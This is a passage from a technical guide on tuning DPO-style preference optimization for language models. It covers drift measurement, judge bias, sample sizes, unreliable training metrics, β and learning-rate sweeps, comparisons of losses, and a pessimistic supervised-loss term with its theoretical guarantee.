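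The two common ways to compute the per-token figure give different results. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 5, and another has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 10. Dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens gives 0.14 nats per token, but averaging the two answers' own rates gives 0.30. Either method works for tracking a single run, but figures from two codebases may not be comparable. The maximum answer length also has to stay fixed, since cutting answers short leaves part of the drift out of the measurement.

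Temperature matters because the samples must come from the distribution whose log-probabilities go into the formula. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 applied to tokens from any other source still gives a non-negative number but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. For example, if the policy gives the two options for a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5, the drift is 0.37 nats. Sampling at temperature 0 always picks the first option, so the plain formula gives 0.59 nats. It is simplest to measure drift at temperature 1, without discarding unlikely tokens.

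Quality is best measured at the sampling temperature users will get. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained a policy on Reddit summaries and tested it on news articles. Its win rate was 36% at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25. A change in sampling settings between checkpoints could therefore easily look like overoptimization.

### What the forward KL adds

The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref, π), is often called the forward KL. Developers can estimate it without generating any text, as in the Pythia sweep, by measuring how much the average log-probability of held-out preferred answers has fallen. If the reference model did not learn to imitate those answers, the same calculation measures only how much less likely they have become, and the result can be negative.

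The two directions respond to different changes, as two invented policies show.

| Change from the reference model | Drift, KL(π, π_ref) | Forward KL, KL(π_ref, π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers are now of a kind that the reference model gives once in a million tries | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Answers that made up half of the reference model's output now make up 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |

The forward KL is sensitive to answers that the policy no longer gives, but it barely changes when the policy starts giving new ones, because held-out data do not contain them. Drift measured on the policy's samples is more sensitive to new behaviour, though a rare but harmful answer may still barely affect it. Neither metric measures whether a change was an improvement.

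### Choosing a judge

Comparisons by human raters are the usual standard for quality. They are expensive, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the size and make-up of the rater pool can bias the results. Most teams therefore use a strong language model for routine checks and have human raters check its judgments on a smaller sample.

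A judge model should compare each pair of answers in both orders. If it picks the same answer twice, that answer wins. If its choice changes with the order, each answer gets half a win. Randomising the order, as in the Pythia sweep, also removes position bias on average and needs half as many calls, but it adds noise because the winner is random for every pair that the judge decides by position.

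Win rates need a separate correction for length. A length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model to predict the judge's choices partly from the difference in length between responses, and then to estimate how often the policy would win if the lengths were equal. The raw win rate is also worth recording, because users may value some of the extra length. The correction does not adjust for other superficial features, such as headings or a confident tone.

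A gold preference model, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, is even cheaper and can score thousands of answers per checkpoint. Unless it also labelled the training pairs, it is another imperfect measure of true quality.

Some failures do not show up in general comparisons. In the safety experiment by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, refusal rates fell sharply on unsafe prompts, which might make up only a tiny part of an ordinary test set. Tests with checkable answers, such as factual questions, code and precise instructions, do not depend on the judge's preferences, so each checkpoint should be evaluated on a small fixed set of them.

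### How many prompts

The standard error of a win rate p on n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 256 prompts and a win rate near 50%, it is 3.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either way.

Detecting a difference between two checkpoints takes more data, since both win rates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs about

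n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25/δ²

independent prompts. For a drop of 2 points, δ is 0.02 and n is about 9,800. With 256 prompts per checkpoint, the smallest drop that one could detect this reliably is about 12 points.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually helps, because a prompt on which both win or both lose adds no noise to the difference. If the verdicts differ on a share q of the prompts, the formula becomes n = 7.84 × (q − δ²)/δ². The last column below assumes q is 20%.

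| Drop in win rate | Prompts per checkpoint, independent | Prompts in total, shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 620 |
| 10 points | 390 | 150 |

The value of q depends on the models and on how random their answers are, so a small pilot should measure it first. At q = 50%, the verdicts are effectively independent, and each checkpoint needs as many prompts as before.

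Measuring drift takes far fewer answers than measuring win rate. If the ±0.16 in Amini's test is the error of the average over all 512 prompts, as the set-up suggests, then one answer per prompt measured the drift to within about 2%. A run's drift is therefore usually much more certain than its win rate.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints by measured win rate also tends to overstate its win rate. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest measurement will, on average, be nearly 5 points above the true win rate. Developers can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. However, adding prompts does not show how much results would vary if the training were repeated. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, for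 instance, reports win rates with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points, but these reflect only variation between test instructions.

### When the judge shares the bias

Random mistakes by a judge make a decline look smaller. If the judge gets a random 20% of its verdicts wrong, a true drop of 2 points appears as 1.2 points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many prompts. A judge's bias that the policy is also learning is worse, because it can make a decline look like an improvement.

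Suppose the true win rate falls from 55% to 50% during training, while the share of prompts on which the policy writes the longer answer rises from 20% to 80%. The judge errs only when the policy's answer is worse but longer, and in those cases it picks that answer a quarter of the time. If length is unrelated to which answer is better, the measured win rate rises from 57% to 60%. A misleading rise like this is a particular danger when the same judge, or a closely related one, also labelled the training pairs, because the policy then scores higher by repeating the judge's mistakes.

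Recent experiments give reasons for caution about both kinds of automated judge. In their 2025 test, Nguyen and colleagues got conflicting results from a reward model and GPT-4 about whether a length penalty helped. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that even explicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback became less accurate when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the answers without changing their meaning. A gold preference model could thus penalise or reward a new style for reasons unrelated to quality.

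Comparing the judge's accuracy against human ratings on a few hundred pairs from an early checkpoint and a few hundred from a late one can show whether the judge becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. An overall agreement rate can hide this decline. A second judge from another model family also helps, though both judges can be biased toward long answers.

### Why loss, margin and accuracy fail

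Developers already have the loss, margin and accuracy for every checkpoint. To test whether such metrics could replace a judge, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates in the Pythia sweep against the training loss and against the implicit reward's accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. DPO and SLiC showed little or no relationship. IPO showed a weak positive one, but only because larger models both fitted the data better and wrote better summaries, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The accuracy would therefore not have helped a developer watching a single run, where model size is fixed.

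Loss on held-out pairs is no better a guide to true quality. In the DPO training curves in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the lowest evaluation loss and the highest win rate occurred at different checkpoints, and higher losses went with better win rates. The paper concludes that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor the quality of a model's answers during training. That goes too far, because answers can be generated and judged at each checkpoint, as they were for these curves, although doing so is expensive.

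Chen and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH with DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 answers at each of several checkpoints. Close to the reference model, the win rate rose with the ranking accuracy. Further away, the win rate fell while the ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. Stopping at the lowest loss would have been too late in this run, whereas the best checkpoints in the 2026 experiments came after the loss had passed its minimum, so no simple correction to the loss would fix both cases.

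Ranking accuracy in that study differs from the accuracy in most DPO logs. It is the share of pairs for which the policy makes the preferred answer at least as likely as the rejected one, π(y_w) ≥ π(y_l), whereas the logged accuracy is the share for which the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer e³⁰ times as likely as the preferred one, which is quite possible for long texts. The pair is correct under the logged accuracy as soon as the reward margin is above zero. At β = 0.1, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the margin reaches 3, by which time the DPO loss on that pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049.

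Such reversals are rare in practice. When the validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, and had mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order. Several well-known open models trained on preferences had ranking accuracies below 60%, partly because longer answers have lower probabilities and preferred answers tend to be longer. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a model can be good at classifying pairs without writing good text.

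The average margin is even harder to interpret, because a few easy pairs can raise it while the margins on difficult pairs stay the same. Its size also depends on β, so margins from runs with different β values are not comparable. These metrics are still useful for catching faults. An accuracy stuck at 50% or a loss that does not fall may mean that the labels are swapped or the learning rate is wrong.

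### How well implicit rewards generalise

The implicit reward generalizes less well than an explicit reward model, so its accuracy on held-out pairs may not show how well it ranks new answers. Lin, Seto and colleagues compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), training both on the same pairs and using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

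The difference carried over to training. Lin and colleagues continued a DPO run for two more rounds on new answers labelled by either an explicit reward model or the policy's own implicit reward. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

To isolate one cause, Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four fixed wordings of each. The explicit reward models and the implicit reward were both perfect on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit reward almost always preferred disagreement when the wording was new.

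An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the whole answer, and paraphrases have similar representations. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so making one way of agreeing more likely can make another that fits the same place less likely. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward was again less robust to paraphrase and translation. When the subject changed instead, for example from general chat to mathematics or code, it did at least as well as the explicit models. This is more favourable than Lin's results, but the two studies used different datasets, so how well implicit rewards work on new subjects is unsettled.

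*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues instead, in its abstract, that DPO generalises less well because it has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones. Razin and colleagues tested this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. These routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than an explicit reward model, but the model could not produce a single valid route. A model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write them. The abstract's other explanation, that large vocabularies with many rare tokens make DPO's learning inefficient, fits better with the paraphrase results.

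Held-out pairs from the original dataset are the easiest test of the implicit reward. As the policy's wording moves away from the dataset's, the logged accuracy on these pairs becomes less informative about the answers the policy now writes. Paraphrasing a few hundred held-out pairs and measuring the accuracy again is a quick way to check whether the model has learned more than particular phrases, but it cannot replace judging the policy's own answers.

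### Reading a log

The following log is invented and describes one epoch of DPO at β = 0.05. Each checkpoint answers the same 2,000 general prompts and 500 unsafe ones. A judge compares each answer with the reference model's, in both orders.

| Epoch | Held-out loss | Accuracy | Margin | Drift (nats) | Tokens per answer | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
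| 0 | 0.693 | – | 0 | 0 | 200 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.643 | 64% | 0.15 | 4 | 210 | 57.0% | 56.5% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 0.600 | 68% | 0.38 | 12 | 240 | 62.5% | 60.8% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.573 | 70% | 0.62 | 27 | 300 | 63.1% | 58.2% | 91% |
| 0.75 | 0.553 | 72% | 0.85 | 46 | 350 | 60.4% | 54.0% | 87% |
| 1.00 | 0.528 | 74% | 1.05 | 66 | 390 | 57.2% | 49.1% | 84% |

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and the accuracy is undefined. The win rate should be 50%, which makes it a check on the judging procedure. A win rate several points away would suggest a fault, such as different sampling settings for the two models.

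At 0.10, the win rate is up by 7 points, several times its standard error of about 1.1, and the answers are hardly longer.

At 0.25 the win rate is still climbing, with or without the length correction. The answers are 20% longer, which accounts for some of the raw gain. Refusals have dropped by 2 points. With 500 prompts that could be chance, but it is a reason to read the answers that were not refusals.

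At 0.50 the raw win rate is the highest in the log, but the 0.6-point gain is well within the noise. The length-controlled win rate has fallen by 2.6 points, and the answers are a quarter longer than at the previous checkpoint. Refusals are now 6 points below the start, too large a drop to be chance. Someone looking only at the raw win rate would choose this checkpoint, or would keep training if they looked at the loss, accuracy or margin instead.

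At 0.75 the raw win rate has begun to fall too. The loss, accuracy and margin have all improved by about as much as in the previous quarter, when the raw win rate was level.

Those three figures are at their best at the end of the epoch, but the length-controlled win rate is about 49%, so at equal length the judge no longer prefers the policy to the model it started from. Drift has grown 5.5-fold since 0.25. Longer answers account for a factor of 1.6, and drift per token accounts for a factor of 3.4, having risen from 0.05 to 0.17 nats as the policy's choice of words moved much further from the reference model's. The checkpoint at 0.25 is the best candidate, subject to another test on new prompts and a closer look at its refusals.

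## Setting the penalty strength, the loss function and the stopping point

A log like this one covers one run with one set of hyperparameters. A different β or learning rate would have moved the peak, perhaps to a better checkpoint than any in the log. Searching for better settings is harder than it looks, because β has a different effect in each loss.

### What β controls

Let Δ be the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, so that the margin is βΔ. IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, so β sets a target of 1/β for Δ, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. In SLiC, 1/β is a cut-off, and pairs beyond it no longer affect training. DPO has neither. Its gradient for one pair is

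−β · σ(−βΔ) · ∇[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)].

The reference model affects the DPO gradient only through each pair's weight, σ(−βΔ). At the start of training, Δ is zero for every pair, so the weight is 0.5 whatever β is. The gradient is also multiplied by β, but this scales every pair's gradient equally, and optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp largely cancel a common scale because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. In practice, β mainly changes how fast a pair's weight shrinks as Δ grows.

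The table gives a pair's weight as a percentage of its weight at the start of training.

| Loss | β | Δ = 5 | Δ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 76% | 24% |
| DPO | 0.01 | 98% | 90% |
| IPO | 0.1 | 50% | −100% |
| IPO | 0.01 | 95% | 80% |
| SLiC | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| SLiC | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

The negative figure means IPO pushes the margin back down. Before the margins have grown, all three losses weight every pair equally and so produce nearly the same updates. How far the policy moves in this phase depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. β limits this movement only later, and a small β may hardly limit it at all.

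The same β can therefore produce different amounts of drift, as IPO's lower drift in the 2024 Pythia sweep showed. Rafailov and colleagues kept the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷ in that sweep, so their curves show the effect of β only at that rate.

Some losses divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, which also changes the scale of β. *When Data is the Algorithm* uses this version of DPO, with β = 5 for most of its models. When both answers are 200 tokens long, this is equivalent to β = 0.025 in standard DPO.

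### Choosing β and the learning rate

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses over at least six values of β each and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. All runs lasted one epoch. The best settings for DPO and IPO varied widely. (The IPO values below are twice the published ones, to match a target margin of 1.)

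| Model and preference data | DPO learning rate | DPO β | IPO β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TL;DR | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 0.01 |

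The best β for DPO ranges from 0.003 to 0.1. A developer can cover that range with four values, each about three times the last (0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1). The best values were at the low end for general chat data and at the high end for summaries and mathematics, so a developer who can test only two or three values can choose them based on the type of data.

The learning rate needs its own sweep. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with DPO over a grid of learning rates and β values. They used 259,000 pairs from Dolci, the open post-training collection of the Olmo 3 models. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would win about 85% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on the fine-tuned starting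 model by 176 points, but the worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO.

On chat benchmarks, the best learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the 0.6B model, 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the 1.7B model and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the three larger models. Several of these values lie at the edge of the grid, so the true optimum may lie outside it. At every size, β = 0.01 gave the best average across all eleven benchmarks, but it was the lowest value tested, so the best β may be lower still.

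Settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. The best setting for the 1.7B model was the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4B model. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated those nine on UltraFeedback, the best setting for the 8B and 14B models changed from a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 to 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.04. The best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other.

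Run length may be part of the reason. UltraFeedback is smaller, so an epoch took 469 updates instead of 2,031. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is almost the same for the two best settings, at 0.0019 and 0.0020. That would make sense if the total distance the model moves during training matters most. But the match could be a coincidence, because the best UltraFeedback setting is at the edge of the grid and each setting was trained with only one seed.

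### One epoch or several, and which checkpoint

One epoch is a sensible default. The four-epoch runs on TL;DR were worse than their starting model by the second epoch. A second epoch is worth trying if the first epoch's last checkpoint is its best. Epochs are a poor unit for comparing runs, because one epoch can mean a few hundred updates or a few thousand.

The planned length also affects a run from the start, because it sets how quickly the learning rate decays. If the rate decays linearly to zero, a one-epoch run ends with tiny updates, while a three-epoch run still has about two thirds of its peak rate after its first epoch. The first-epoch checkpoint of a longer run therefore can't be used in place of a one-epoch run.

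Saving checkpoints within the epoch requires little beyond storage and evaluation, and the best checkpoint has come as early as the first tenth of the epoch. Checkpoints also help to identify bad settings before training ends. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings in the Qwen3 grid already resembled the final ranking, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 (1 would be the same order). For the 4B model, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end. Judging settings earlier is riskier. In one UltraFeedback series, the correlation was only 0.08 at about 20% of training but rose to 0.72 by 30%.

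Checkpoints have to be chosen by measured quality, because validation loss is as unreliable for choosing settings as it is for deciding when to stop training. In the Qwen3 grid, the setting with the lowest validation loss had a chat score that was, on average, 62% of the way from the best to the worst.

The best setting also depends on which quality developers measure. Rankings of the settings were fairly consistent across four chat benchmarks, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84, but often differed across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. At 8B, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the chat benchmarks and ten times higher for the other tests. Developers therefore have to decide beforehand which scores they want to raise and which they only need to keep from falling.

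### Moving the reference model

DPO normally keeps the reference model fixed. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), whose group also compared the eight losses, tried two ways of updating it during training. The soft version replaces the reference model's parameters at every step with a weighted average of those parameters and the policy's. The hard version copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps.

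A hard update returns every Δ to zero. At β = 0.1, this raises the weight of a pair with Δ = 20 from 0.12 back to 0.5. The team hypothesizes that shrinking weights flatten the loss, so a policy that has begun to lower the probability of both answers has trouble reversing this, and that a reset helps it do so. In the toy problem with 27 paths, averaged over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability to paths outside the comparison, while both versions with a moving reference model reduced the probability of those paths.

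Updating the reference model during training raised win rates on TL;DR by 8.4 points for DPO and 14.3 for IPO with a 6.9B Pythia model. The gains on Arena-Hard with Llama 3 8B were 9.5 points for DPO and 15.1 for IPO. IPO may have gained more because each reset of the reference model moves its target another 1/β away.

These are best scores, but the paper also compares quality at equal drift from the original fine-tuned model. With Pythia 2.8B trained on HH, the versions with a moving reference model had higher quality ratings at the same drift. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because GPT-4 rated responses to only 150 provocative prompts.

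Resetting the reference model seems to conflict with the advice of Kim and colleagues to keep the original one, since repeated resets can compound the same learned reward. Their setting differs, though, because they collect new preference pairs between rounds. In either setting, β no longer limits the distance from the original model after a reset. A fair trial of resetting should measure drift from the original model and also run ordinary DPO at a smaller β.

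*sDPO* (2024) applies a similar idea in stages, using increasingly aligned reference models built from the fine-tuned one. In a preliminary test with 7B models, a 7B reference model already trained with DPO gave better results than a much stronger 70B one. The test compared final performance, not quality at equal drift.

### A different β for each batch or pair

A fixed β applies the same penalty strength to clear and doubtful preference pairs. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two methods that vary it. β-DPO adjusts β according to the quality of the pairs and filters out outliers that would distort the adjustment. ε-DPO sets β separately for each pair, based on how the pair behaves at slightly higher and lower values. Both methods make the results less sensitive to the initial β, but each adds a setting of its own, such as the strength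 of the filter.

There is little evidence that adapting the penalty strength β during training beats a well-tuned constant. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), β-DPO won 57.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO after 104 updates. That result comes from one training seed and one setting, so it doesn't show how the win rate changes with drift. The estimate is also likely to be imprecise, since another variant's win rate of 52.2% had a confidence interval from 45.8% to 58.7%.

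### Doing without a reference model

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token. Let s be an answer's log-probability divided by its length. The loss is

−log σ( β(s_w − s_l) − γ ),

where γ is a target margin. A pair's weight is σ(γ − β(s_w − s_l)), so it falls to one half when the preferred answer leads by γ/β nats per token, and β sets how sharply it falls around that point. The ratio that Gorbatovski and colleagues used for chat, γ/β = 0.5, corresponds to a lead of 100 nats between two 200-token answers.

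Dividing by length removes the direct advantage of longer or shorter answers. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but the loss then has no measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so drift depends even more on the learning rate and the number of updates. SimPO's two settings are also hard to choose. *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces them with a single threshold, taken from the distribution of reward gaps in the data.

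The 2025 comparison plots quality against drift for SimPO and the other seven losses, and SimPO's results are close to those of DPO and IPO. These curves have limited precision because the team used only one learning rate for SimPO at 8B and measured drift on answers sampled at temperature 0.9 from the 40 most likely tokens, which gives a biased estimate.

### How much the loss matters after tuning

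The same study is the best available test of whether one loss outperforms another. It first appeared in 2025, and the version published at ICML in 2026 covers three model families. The table gives each method's best result. The chat columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column shows the average success rate on six sets of math problems, which can be scored without a judge.

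| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.0% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 10.6% | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 10.7% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 10.4% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 10.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6% | 23.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 10.6% | 20.8% | 30.8% |

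The first four losses depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. ORPO scores an answer by its odds, π/(1 − π), instead of by a ratio to a reference model. At 8B, the four losses' results are within 1.5 points of each other, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.8, so the table gives no reason to prefer one of them. SLiC was not among the eight losses.

The last four losses push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately, which constrains the common level of the two scores. DPO leaves that level free, so probability can move to answers nobody compared. All four losses did worse on the two larger models, although the constraint might be expected to help. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that it uses up capacity the model needs for ranking harder pairs. A small neural network behaved that way in their controlled test, but this is still a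 hypothesis for language models.

Tuning mattered more than the choice among the first four. Adding a tunable β raised the 8B chat result by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. On TL;DR, the gains were 7 and 43 points, respectively. Researchers who tune their own method but run DPO at a default setting can easily find an advantage of that size.

The gradients may explain why DPO and IPO give such similar results. At DPO's best β for the 8B model, 0.003, a pair keeps at least half of its starting weight until Δ reaches 366 nats, and at IPO's best β it does so until Δ reaches 250 nats. For much of a one-epoch run, each loss probably gives most pairs about the same weight, in which case the shape of the loss hardly matters.

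The loss can still affect how easily a run goes wrong. When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against the learning rate divided by β, quality generally fell less readily with losses that use a reference model than with those based on odds, although it peaked no higher. For a team that can do only a few runs, that tolerance is a better reason to choose DPO or IPO than any difference in best score.

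### A sweep plan

For a model of about 8 billion parameters trained on 60,000 preference pairs, a suitable grid uses one loss, four values of β (0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) and three learning rates (3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶). In simulations by Mahadik and colleagues, adaptive search methods beat random search only with a budget of many full runs, so a plain grid is good enough here.

| Stage | Runs | Checkpoints judged | Prompts per checkpoint | Judge calls |
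|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train to 30% of the epoch | 12 | 48 (at 5, 10, 20 and 30%) | 500 | 48,000 |
| Finish the better half | 6 | 18 (at 50, 75 and 100%) | 500 | 18,000 |
| Retest the leaders | – | 4 | 4,000 new | 32,000 |
| Repeat the winner with new seeds | 2 | 2 | the same 4,000 | 16,000 |

The judge compares each answer with the reference model's in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. All runs follow the learning-rate schedule for the full epoch, and the second stage resumes them instead of restarting them. Runs should be ranked by their best checkpoint so far, not their latest, because a run that peaked at 10% and then declined may still have produced the best model. For the same reason, the early checkpoints of abandoned runs remain candidates.

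The sweep requires the equivalent of at most 9.8 full training runs. Each Qwen3 8B run on UltraFeedback took about 19 hours on a single H100 GPU or the equivalent, so the sweep would take roughly 185 GPU-hours. A run on the larger Dolci dataset took about 105 GPU-hours, so the same sweep would take about 1,000. Evaluation adds substantially to these totals, and accounted for 29% of all the computing in that study.

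If the leading setting is at the edge of the grid, the next value beyond it should be run before the retest. Any checkpoint that fails the fixed tests for refusals, facts or precise instructions should be excluded. Of the rest, the best choice is the checkpoint with the highest length-controlled win rate on the new prompts, unless another with less drift is within 2 points. The one with less drift is then preferable, because 2 points is about the smallest difference that 4,000 shared prompts can reliably detect, and too little drift usually harms quality less than too much. If the repeated runs differ from each other by more than the top checkpoint's lead, that lead was probably chance, and the leading checkpoint with the least drift is the safer choice. If no checkpoint clearly beats the reference model, the reference model should stay in use.

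## Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers

Tuning β and the learning rate controls how far a policy moves, but not whether the probability goes to good answers or to answers nobody compared. A common remedy is to add the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer:

combined loss = DPO loss − w · log π(y_w),

where w is the weight of the new term. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derived this loss from a pessimistic objective.

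### From a cautious valuation to a supervised loss

Many reward functions fit the same comparisons about equally well and differ mainly on answers that no rater saw. Liu and colleagues value each policy with a reward function chosen to make that policy look bad:

V(π) = min over r of { η · [E_π r − E_base r − β · KL(π, π_ref)] + L(r) }.

Here L(r) is the reward-fitting loss on the comparisons, E_base is an average over answers from a baseline policy, and η sets the weight of the low valuation relative to the fit. The method returns the policy with the highest V. The baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Without it, subtracting a constant from every reward would lower the valuation without affecting the fit.

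This is pessimism in the sense used earlier. Lowering the reward of an answer that appears often in the data worsens the fit to that data. But if an answer never appears, its reward can fall without affecting the fit, which lowers the estimated value of any policy that relies on it.

Computing V directly would require a search over reward functions for every policy. Liu and colleagues therefore exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward function is chosen first and the policy responds to it. The policy's problem is then the familiar penalised objective. Its solution is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and its best value is β log Z, which leaves

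min over r of { η · [β log Z − E_base r] + L(r) }.

The quantity β log Z is a soft maximum of the reward, so it is large if any answer has a very high reward, whether or not that answer appears in the comparisons. Penalising it lowers rewards that neither the data nor the baseline supports.

DPO's substitution, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, now turns L(r) into the DPO loss. In the bracket, the log Z terms cancel. After dropping a constant, the result is

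DPO loss + ηβ · E_base[−log π(y)].

The weight w is therefore ηβ. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred answers, the new term is the supervised loss on those answers. If the baseline is the reference model, the new term is the forward KL plus a constant. The supervised loss adds almost no computation because DPO already computes log π(y_w).

### How the term breaks a tie

In the three-answer example, policies A and B had the same DPO loss of 0.626 at β = 0.1, although B gave the uncompared answer 90% of the time. The supervised loss is −log 0.64 = 0.45 for A and −log 0.08 = 2.53 for B, so any positive weight w on it gives A the lower total loss.

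If each answer has its own logit, a DPO gradient step leaves the third answer's logit unchanged. A supervised step on the first answer, starting from policy B, lowers that logit by 0.90 times the step size. Adding the supervised term therefore changes the direction of the update, while changing β only rescales the DPO step for each pair.

The policy (0.80, 0.20, 0) has the same DPO loss as policy A, but its supervised loss is only 0.22, so its combined loss is lower. Minimizing the combined loss therefore favors removing the third answer, even though the comparison contains no evidence against it. This is sensible when most uncompared answers are bad, but it also removes good alternatives.

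### The guarantee and a counterexample

Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for the version before the exchange. With N comparisons, the shortfall against a target policy shrinks as 1/√N, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover that policy. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward lies between 0 and R and is in the set of reward functions considered. It also requires η and β to shrink as 1/√N. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 14 at R = 1 and 22,000 at R = 5, so the bound is more informative about how fast the shortfall shrinks than about how large it is.

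The guarantee carries over to the combined loss only if the exchange is exact. Liu and colleagues prove that it is exact when the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members, or when a slightly weaker condition holds. Linear models form a convex set, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any network of that size.

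Huang and colleagues prove that the single-policy guarantee can fail without convexity. Their counterexample builds on the earlier four-answer example, in which the first answer is safe, the second is rare and the best, and the third is rare and worthless. The model can represent only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare answers, so it can represent only the two corresponding policies.

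If neither rare answer appears in the data, both policies have the same DPO loss. They also have the same supervised loss, because they give the first and fourth answers identical probabilities and differ only by swapping the probabilities of the two rare answers, which the reference model writes equally often. Huang and colleagues use the reference model as the baseline, but using the preferred answers would not help, since those would all be the first or fourth answer. The two policies have the same combined loss for every value of w, so training may return the one with the swapped rewards. At β = 0.1 that policy scores only 0.03, while always giving the first answer scores 0.5.

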